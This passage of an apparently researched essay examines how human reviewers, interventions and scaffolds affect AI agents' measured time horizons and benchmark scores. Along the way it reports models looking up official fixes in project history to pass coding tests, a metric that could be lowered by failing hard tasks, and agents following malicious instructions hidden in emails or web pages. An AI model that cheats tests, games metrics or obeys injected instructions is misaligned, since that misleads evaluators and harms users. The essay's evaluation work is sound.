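$$0.707 + 0.293 \times 0.5 \times 0.707 = 0.811$$

The horizon is then ln 0.5 / ln 0.811 = 3.3 hours, less than half of the 7.7 hours with a perfect reviewer. Shorter segments barely help, because this reviewer misses half of the failures however often they check. The rate of fatal errors therefore can't fall below half the original rate, and the horizon can't exceed 4 hours. In general, the limit is the original horizon divided by the share of failures that the reviewer misses. To get from 2 hours to Claude Sonnet 4.5's chat figure of 19 hours through checks and retries alone, the reviewer would have to catch at least 89% of failures.

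That may be hard for people to do. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people reviewed real agents' work and failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those five, they knew the result was wrong but couldn't find the agent's first mistake, partly because they expected it to correct itself later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks not designed to expose those defects.

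Reviewers can also make results worse. Crandall and colleagues mention in a footnote that human interaction may lower a robot's performance. For example, if a reviewer rejects good work, the system has to try again, and the new attempt may be wrong.

### When a retry fails in the same way

The example's least realistic assumption is probably that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. METR found that GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, which suggests that a retry after a failure is less likely to succeed. Suppose that 2-hour segments follow the same pattern and that the system succeeds half the time on the variable ones. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success, as in the example, but allowing a retry raises the chance only to 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 58%, compared with 75% if the attempts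 were independent. The horizon with 2-hour segments falls from 4.8 hours to about 2.6, and even unlimited retries would raise it only to 3.4.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which estimated the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs. If runs were independent and all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the ordinary horizon would be four times this length under Ord's model. The measured ratio was only about 2.3 to 2.4. Repeated runs of a task therefore tend to end the same way, as Nguyen and Fithian also found.

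A reviewer who explains what went wrong can help the system finish segments that it would fail however often it retried. Suppose a hint gives the system an even chance on the third of segments where it would otherwise always fail. The success rate with one retry is then 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 75%, which brings the horizon back to 4.8 hours. This reviewer intervenes exactly as often as one who only says "try again", but the horizon is nearly twice as long. If real tasks are like this, the information in an intervention matters at least as much as the number of interventions, and a 19-hour figure from chat could reflect a few well-informed corrections rather than dozens of checks.

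### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord no longer thinks that the failure rate is constant. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve. For a system with a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimates *k* at around 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for humans, so a human with the same 50% horizon as an AI system would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had earlier suggested that humans might be better at recovering from their mistakes.

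When *k* is 0.6 in the checkpoint example, the horizon depends heavily on whether each check resets the failure rate. If every segment is like a new task, with a high failure rate at the start, the horizon is 4.8 hours with 2-hour or 1-hour segments and 4.9 hours with half-hour segments, so more frequent checks gain almost nothing. If the failure rate instead keeps falling throughout the project, a perfect reviewer with 1-hour segments extends the horizon past 50 hours.

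We cannot determine from time horizon data which of these is closer to the truth. Zhao proves that a curve with a falling failure rate can come from tasks whose individual failure rates are constant or even rising, if some tasks are harder than others. Average success across the set drops quickly at first because of the hard tasks, then more slowly because of the easy ones. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

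Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own, which is an assumption behind the checkpoint example. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through a chain of simple multiplications and additions, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, another open model, the gap between a 48-step and a 96-step task was 31.5 percentage points. Zhao traced most of Qwen's gap to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and very little to the request for more steps.

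These were small models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real projects. If the direction does, giving the system only the material for the current segment makes that segment easier, even without any checking, and leaving it with the whole project will probably lead to more failures than the example predicts.

### Scores that count interventions

A test can make human help explicit by setting an intervention budget, which is the most interventions, or minutes of attention, that it allows. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, or TCR@k, as

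$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with } k \text{ or fewer interventions}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

TCR@0 is the completion rate with no help, and TCR@∞ is the rate with unlimited help. Plotting the values in between shows how much each extra intervention adds. Researchers could also report time horizons for different intervention budgets. The checkpoint table in effect does this, listing 7.7 hours for about 8 checks and 13.5 hours for 27.

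In their work on AI agent security, Kolluri and colleagues also report the total number of interventions across all completed tasks, which they call the human-in-the-loop load. An agent that reads an email or a web page may follow malicious instructions hidden in it, so many products ask the user to approve every action with real consequences. Kolluri and colleagues compare this approach with three designs that track which data is trustworthy and ask for approval only when an action would break a security rule. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

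| Design | TCR@0 | Total intervention load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic: approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with data tracking | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides: also hides untrusted data from the planning model | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia: also plans around the security rules | 59.1% | about 17 |

The share of tasks completed without approvals more than doubles from the first row to the last, even with the same model. With unlimited approvals (TCR@∞), the designs complete broadly similar shares, so reporting only that figure would miss most of the difference.

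Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants. They counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a human would have approved them. Each intervention therefore gives the system permission but no new information, so TCR@k in this form can't be used to measure how much a correction or a hint would help. The load also excludes failed tasks, so a system can lower it by failing tasks that need many approvals. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia had a load of 19.2 and completed 73.2% of tasks, while Fides had a load of 36.8 and completed 75.7%. The difference in completion is far too small to explain why Prudentia's load was about half that of Fides.

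The number of interventions can also fall without saving the user much effort. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list. The user can approve each action separately, or vouch for the email once and let the agent carry out the list. Vouching for the email reduces the number of approvals from ten to one, but the user has to read the whole email and judge all ten items together.

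Writing for METR, Kwa argues that fewer interventions may each take more labour. If a better model works for 90 minutes instead of 45 but then takes 10 minutes to correct instead of 5, its fan-out, the number of copies one person can supervise, is still 10. Olsen and Goodrich similarly imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time, but only after the user has written its instructions in formal logic. Writing them could take more time than the extra independence saves. To work out how much faster AI makes research, Kwa would measure the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the work themselves.

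A test can also fix the result and measure how much help a system needs to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an evaluation called READY, in which two systems scored 0.3 percentage points apart when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The first needed about a third more review, a difference that their scores without human help did not show.

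Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a ratio for AI systems that do chemistry research:

$$R_H = \frac{\text{mandatory human gates}}{\text{consequential decisions}}$$

A mandatory gate is a point where the ordinary workflow can't continue until a person acts, such as when a person has to verify a laboratory protocol before the instruments run it. Setting initial constraints, watching the work, inspecting it afterwards and having an emergency stop don't count as gates if the system could otherwise carry on.

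The ratio depends heavily on which decisions count as consequential. In the 98-action run that ended with a misdirected message, only two actions changed anything in the outside world. If both had needed approval, the ratio would be 100% if only those two counted as consequential, and about 2% (2/98) if every action did. The ratio also excludes help that the system didn't have to wait for. Someone in a chat may save the whole task by correcting a wrong assumption, but the ratio is zero if the system would have carried on without the correction.

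## Tests that change the software around a model with no person involved

Part of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2-hour benchmark figure and its 19-hour chat figure could come from software, because METR's scaffold and a chat product give the model different tools and instructions. Evaluators can measure the effect of the software by running one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds, without human help. The measured differences range from undetectable to about 25 percentage points, and one published gap turned out to be a grading error.

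### What a scaffold does during a run

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out the commands it writes. The set-up in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, is typical. The tasks are 484 real issues that people reported in open-source Python projects, and a run goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the issue, a list of tools and a budget in tokens, the word fragments in which developers count text.
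2. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to search the files.
3. The scaffold runs the call in an isolated Linux environment and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the whole conversation back with a reminder of the remaining budget, and the model chooses its next action.
5. The loop ends when the model submits its work or goes over budget. Unit tests then check the result.

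The conversation is the model's only memory of the run, and the model rereads it at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200. Epoch AI allows 20 million tokens of rereading and 2 million of new text. Some scaffolds shorten the history by summarising or dropping older parts, but the model may then lose something it needs later. Scaffolds can also retry failed requests or start sub-agents, which are copies of the model with narrower jobs.

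### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, so some people suspect METR's measurements understate what the models can do because METR uses simpler scaffolds. METR (2026) tested this in February on its enlarged task suite.

METR's ReAct scaffold is the plain loop described above. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one sub-agent advises on strategy before each action, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is a plain loop with a better file-editing tool. Claude Code is a loop whose main agent can start sub-agents to search code or plan. Both products also have much more elaborate prompts, which include instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

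| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Token budget | How often the developer's scaffold had the longer horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% of resamples |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% of resamples |

The last column comes from redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating both horizons each time. A result near 50% means neither scaffold has an advantage. The GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant. METR's earlier trials of Claude Code and Codex with other models also found no major improvements.

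Horizon estimates are so imprecise that this doesn't rule out a moderate difference. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit Codex better. It doubted that using this version would more than double the horizon, and doubling a 2-hour horizon would only raise it to 4 hours.

METR checked some mundane explanations. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored those runs. It also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the horizon barely changed.

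The transcripts suggest another reason why the commercial scaffolds did no better. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report and an offer to do more, such as committing the changes, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at step 4 that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and often check on the work. A programmer who saw that plan might have objected at step 2. So METR's result shows that Claude Code is about as good as a plain loop when Opus 4.5 works alone, but not which is better when somebody is there to respond.

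### When the scaffold changes the score

Other comparisons have found much larger effects. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, normally tests every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold with a command line and no specialised tools. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it also ran three OpenAI models in Codex on a harder set of coding tasks:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference |
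| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The smallest model trails the largest by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. The gap between scaffolds was largest for the older GPT-5, at 25%. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic reported from its own set-up.

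Epoch AI likewise found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15%. It thinks scaffolds matter most for weaker models. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly.

METR had chosen a scaffold that suited each model, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. Its preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. CAIS uses the same bare scaffold for every model to keep its comparisons fair, which puts a model that works best with particular editing tools at a disadvantage. The choice of scaffold probably matters a lot when one of the options fits the model poorly, and much less when both suit it.

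The logistic curve for GPT-5 gives a rough way to convert percentage-point gains into changes in time horizon. On tasks where a system succeeds half the time, a gain of 4 points corresponds to a horizon about 1.2 times as long. A gain of 11 points corresponds to 1.7 times, and one of 25 points to nearly 4 times. If Sonnet 4.5's curve has a similar slope, a scaffold would have to raise its success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to about 86% to take its horizon from 2 hours to 19, a larger gain than any of these comparisons found.

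Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, and published the logs. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a later version of that data to estimate how well a ranking of models survives a change of scaffold. With many tasks, their measure is approximately

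$$\rho \approx \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2}$$

where σ²_M is the variation due to lasting differences between models, and σ²_MA is the variation due to some models suiting some scaffolds better. A value of 1 would mean that every scaffold ranks the models in the same order. The estimates run from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where systems try to reproduce scientific results. At 0.151, the fit between model and scaffold accounts for more than five times as much variation as the models themselves.

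These figures are rough, since each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of that benchmark's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. They also found that changing the scaffold probably has more effect than changing the model on which individual tasks get solved. So two scaffolds with the same time horizon, like METR's pairs, could be succeeding on different tasks.

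Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that some of the apparent scaffold effect on this leaderboard came from the grading software. In one benchmark, an AI system changes flight bookings for a customer played by another language model. A general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark on the tasks that involved the booking database. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without triggering that ending. Only 51% of its runs were graded, compared with 98% for the other scaffold, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded runs as failures.

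When Liu graded the missing runs, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, so a run could pass without doing anything useful. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%, but that increase included 23 runs in which the system had made the right change and originally got no credit. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning in October 2026. Hardy and colleagues' estimate for this benchmark may include the same error, though their highest and lowest figures come from other benchmarks.

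### Costs, failures and token budgets

Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ in ways that would matter to a supervisor, such as how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For either model, changing the scaffold moved the success rate by at most 8 percentage points, which could be chance with only 50 tasks. But the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold. Some of that gap may exist only because the scaffolds report tokens differently.

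The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose often stopped when it got stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or used up its allowed steps, while OpenCode tended to run out of time. A supervisor could give Goose a hint when it stopped, but with OpenHands would first have to notice that the solution was wrong. The same person might therefore help one scaffold much more than another with the same solo score, but Vats and Golev didn't test this.

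Token limits can also reduce a system's performance. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests with too small a token budget underestimate a model's horizon, and raising the limit meaningfully lengthened its own estimates. The Decoder reports that success rates in the institute's tests rose by up to 25% with more computing, and that newer models gained the most. A bigger budget helps only if the old one was limiting the model, which would explain why METR saw so little change when it quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5.

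Adding software around a model can also cause new failures. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, written skills and specialist sub-agents to a scaffold in stages while the model stays the same. Some leading systems then failed tasks they had previously solved.

### How evaluators bring out a model's best performance

When METR adjusts a scaffold on its practice tasks, or development set, it has to decide which failures to fix. Its written guidelines, which METR (2024) described as reasoned guesses, sort failures into types and treat each differently:

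- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and one simple fix works for nearly every task. For example, a bug might cut off the task instructions. Evaluators should fix all of these, even during the final test.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development set, but must leave them alone in the final test.
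- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A system that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will miss errors. Evaluators can either fix these during the final test or try to fix them beforehand and then accept what remains.

Doing too little of this work can make a model seem less able than it is. On 195 fairly easy tasks, METR (2024) found that an early, barely adapted version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30% in the same basic scaffold. METR's own improvements, including better tools and a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions, raised it only to 38%, and that gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so evaluators can easily lower a score by accident.

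Tuning on the test tasks causes the opposite error. Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good scaffolds on 50 tasks, each with a true success rate of 50%, and reports the best score. If the runs are independent, chance alone will make that score about 8 points too high on average, as much as the largest difference Vats and Golev found. Running the winner on fresh tasks removes this bias. METR also treats it as a warning sign when a score is much higher on the development set than on the test set.

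A scaffold can also overstate a model's ability by giving it access to the answers. CAIS found that models with an unrestricted command line could look up the official fix in a project's stored history or download the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant websites, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to find the answers.

METR's list of spurious failures includes asking a human for clarification and waiting for approval. These are failures in a test with no human, but they may be the right behavior in a chat. Making a model better at working alone could therefore make it worse at working with people. According to the guidelines, an attentive person with no special expertise should also be able to spot and correct the spurious failures that come from a model's habits. Users often make such corrections, so a well-prepared solo test already includes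 some of the benefit of having a person present.

The guidelines allow an evaluator to patch a spurious failure during a test run and let the system continue. This counts as an intervention, but fixing the scaffold and restarting the run doesn't, even though the person may have contributed the same information.

### The C compiler and help written in advance

Help of this kind can also support much larger projects. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which its researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini reports that the agents worked for two weeks without internet access or active human intervention. They used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, which cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler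 that can build a working version of the Linux operating system.

Carlini mostly stayed out of the sessions and worked on the software around them. Claude Code normally stops at some point and waits for a person, so Carlini put it in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended. To claim a job, an agent wrote a small file to a shared folder, which kept two agents from working on the same thing. Carlini specified some of the compiler's design, but says that most of the effort went into the tests and feedback that let the agents judge their own progress. Several changes were responses to particular problems:

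| Problem | What Carlini changed |
| --- | --- |
| The agents made mistakes that the existing tests didn't catch | Wrote new tests for those mistakes |
| Left alone, they would spend hours running tests | Added a fast option that runs 1% or 10% of them |
| New features kept breaking old ones | Set up automatic checks on every change, with stricter rules |
| All 16 agents hit the same bug while building Linux and overwrote each other's fixes | Built most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with Claude's |
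| The agents kept rewriting functions that already existed | Gave one agent the job of merging duplicates |

The GCC change probably mattered most. If the build worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could narrow down which of those files caused the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Carlini had split one huge task into many smaller ones. People also give this kind of help in chat, but here software applied the idea repeatedly without further human attention.

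The automatic tests did the job of the reviewer in the earlier checkpoint example. They checked the work constantly, and the agents could retry as often as necessary. As with the reviewer, a mistake that the tests miss stays in the code. Carlini says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. A C compiler is unusually well suited to this because large test suites and a trusted compiler to compare against already existed, and few projects start with either.

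Whether the agents worked alone depends on whether we count a single session or the whole two-week project as the task. Nobody answered questions or corrected the code during a session, but Carlini watched what went wrong and changed the conditions for later sessions. He added the GCC comparison after the agents got stuck and the stricter checks near the end, so both were interventions in the project.

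A prompt, plan or test suite written before the work starts also contains human judgement, and it may prevent more mistakes than a live correction would. Its author has to guess what will go wrong, while someone who steps in later has already seen it. A general instruction to keep a to-do list contains almost no information about a particular job, so it makes sense to treat it as part of the scaffold, but a test suite written for one compiler contains a great deal. If another system gets the same tests at the start and nobody changes them, that system still works without interventions, but its result only shows what it can do with those tests.

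The agents also reached a limit that better tests didn't remove. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's remaining weaknesses, but the agents' changes frequently broke something else. The finished compiler still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces runs less efficiently than GCC's does with all optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes him comparing it to a competent textbook compiler from a strong undergraduate team.

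Carlini reports the cost of running the agents but not the hours spent on the tests and the loop, so we can't work out how much human time the compiler took. Carlini also didn't run a second team of agents with only the first day's tests, so we don't know how much of the compiler Opus 4.6 would have finished without further human help.

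## Experiments with people or simulated users in the loop

Smaller tasks let researchers make the comparison that Carlini's project lacked. In METR's November 2026 pilot on speeding up a training script, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud varied the model instead of the human help. The Fable 5 group took 4.4 hours and the Opus 4.6 group took eight, which METR counts as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Both groups had a person working with a model, so the ratio of 1.8 measures the newer model's advantage when someone is steering, not how much the steering added. Fable 5 might have got just as far alone, or got stuck in the first hour, and the ratio would still be 1.8. Measuring the effect of steering also requires runs by each model with nobody helping.

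The ratio also depends on the chosen endpoint. The easy improvements to a script usually come early, and the last few hours may yield very little. If the Opus 4.6 group was improving only slowly by hour five, a slightly better model could reach the same point hours sooner. For now, the pilot's method is more interesting than the ratio, partly because everyone worked on a single task and METR published the results as a research note, a format it reviews less than its full research posts.

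### Timing people who run several agents

METR tried a fixed task after its earlier design ran into problems. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result is now out of date because the developers were using tools from February to June 2025.

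A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and the new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition.

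Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while the agent was busy. Suppose an agent works on a bug for 50 minutes while the developer spends 10 minutes answering its questions and 40 on another job. The bug took 50 minutes by the clock but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. If the developer runs three agents at once, the clock times for an hour's work could add up to nearly three hours. A budget of active human time avoids this double counting, as long as participants can accurately record what they were attending to.

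### Giving help in measured amounts

Other researchers have kept the model the same and varied the help. Microsoft's Magentic-UI is a web-browsing agent whose user can edit its plan before it starts, answer its questions and take over the browser. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires looking things up and working with files. The help came from a language model simulating the user. In one version, the simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model than the GPT-4o that ran the agent. In the other, it was also GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

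| Help | Questions completed | Questions where the agent asked for help | Requests per such question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Simulated user with a written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The agent's requests for help can't explain the whole 21.6-point gain in the last row. The gain is about 35 questions, and the agent asked for help on only about 16. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plan before the work began. On 18% of the questions, the user gave the final answer itself because the agent never produced one.

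That last kind of help is a problem because the written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers tuned the simulated user's instructions so that it would guide the agent only indirectly, and found that it gave the answer away on 6% of questions when the agent produced its own final answer. That figure excludes the 18% where the simulated user answered, which it could have done by taking the answer from the plan. In the worst case, 18 of the 21.6 points come from a simulated user that already had the answer.

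The stronger simulated user had no plan to copy from. With its help, Magentic-UI scored 42.6%, almost the same as the 42.5% it scored on GAIA's separate test set when o4-mini ran the agent with no user. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that occasional advice from o4-mini worked about as well as having o4-mini run the agent. Either a little good advice helps a lot, or o4-mini was answering a fair number of questions outright.

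*Magentic-UI* describes these gains as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. That would follow if their interventions always helped, but users can also interrupt a run that was going well.

In *UpBench*, a benchmark from the freelance marketplace Upwork, human experts supply the feedback. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 322 jobs that real clients had paid for, choosing simple ones with a fixed price and clear requirements. Freelancers with experience in each field wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, such as a required file type or a maximum length. They marked each submission pass or fail on every criterion and explained why in a comment.

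Upwork announced that help from human experts raised completion rates by up to 70% compared with agents working alone. That figure is the best case, and because it is a relative gain, the starting rate could still be low. A rise from 10% to 17%, for example, is a 70% improvement. The experts' comments are also unusually informative, because they list the criteria the agent failed, with explanations, and so show exactly what the next round of marking will check. A good client might give a freelancer the same information, but rarely as an itemised list.

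This format could measure fairly directly how much information an intervention carries. An evaluator could reveal one failed criterion at a time and count how many the agent needs before its work passes. An agent that passes after seeing one criterion gets much less help than one that needs nine, even if both finish the task.

In other tests the agent has to notice that it needs help. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified issues rewritten to leave out important details. A simulated user had the full issue and answered the agent's questions. Interaction raised success rates by up to 74% over working from the vague version alone. But the models were poor at telling vague issues from complete ones, so how often they asked questions depended heavily on whether their instructions pushed them to.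 These models are old now, and newer ones may be better at this.

A person can also help by checking at the right moments. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise commercial agents before designing their schedule of checks. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to look. One said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. In the later experiment, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end. Participants repaired the errors they found, so the benefit was mainly time saved, whereas in the Magentic-UI test it was extra questions completed.

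### When a conversation makes the result worse

AI models can perform much worse when a request is spread over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems into pieces. A simulated user with access to the whole instruction then revealed the pieces over several turns. The user might ask for a function that sorts customers, then mention that it should skip closed accounts, and later explain how to break ties. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the whole instruction came in one message.

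The models did this badly even though they could try again after each new piece, and a single correct attempt counted as success. They did nearly as well as normal when all the pieces arrived in one message, so cutting up the text wasn't the cause. When the pieces arrived one at a time, the models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep parts of their first answer after the user had supplied the missing fact. Their best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

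All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure describes only that generation. The models were also not told that the instruction would come in pieces or encouraged to ask questions. Talking to a user helped in the experiment with vague software issues, but the two results are compatible because their baselines differ. That experiment compared talking to a user with never getting the missing details. Laban and colleagues compared it with getting all the details at the start, and it can be worse than that.

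If people wrote equally complete requests in chat and in single API requests, long conversations with models like these would tend to lower the success rate in chat. A higher success rate in chat therefore needs another explanation, such as corrections that contain new information or a different choice of tasks.

Performance can also fall when the user has to do part of the work. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to talk a simulated customer through changing the settings on a faulty phone. Agents did significantly better when they could change the settings themselves. In some of the cases they failed, they knew the fix but couldn't get the customer to carry it out.

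Real people had even more trouble in a randomised study from Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK a written medical scenario and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

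When given the scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them.

Some participants left out symptoms that mattered, much as the simulated user in Laban's experiment held back parts of the instruction. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but about half of the correct suggestions did not appear in participants' final answers. Participants had to pick the right suggestion out of several without medical training.

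These were 2024 models, and model assistance has since become much more useful. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models working alone often beat the novices using them, which partly replicates the Oxford result with stronger models.

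The gain for the person can also shrink on physical tasks, where a novice still has to carry out even correct instructions by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, though the first group finished cell culture about six days sooner. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, the researchers estimated that assistance multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so either a modest loss or a large gain is possible.

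The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came mainly from tasks where people made decisions. The estimate for tasks where they created something, such as text, was positive but uncertain, because only about a tenth of the data came from them.

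Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate AI agents and had people accept or reject a recommendation, so they resemble approving an agent's actions more than working through a draft in chat.

### Why the same help can raise or lower success

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose a system completes a share *p* of its tasks alone. A person who steers it rescues a share *g* of the tasks it would have failed and spoils a share *f* of those it would have completed. The success rate with help is then

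$$p' = p\,(1-f) + (1-p)\,g$$

Take someone who rescues 40% of failures and spoils 10% of good work:

| System alone | With this person | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 85% | −5 points |

The person behaves the same way in every row of the table. As the system improves from the top row to the bottom, the person has fewer failures to rescue and more good work to spoil, so the same help changes from a large benefit to a small harm. The medical chatbots were near the bottom at naming conditions, and GPT-4o was near the top on GAIA. Help that benefited an older model can therefore harm a newer one on the same tasks, although people also tend to give better models harder tasks, which makes them fail more often and moves them back up the table.

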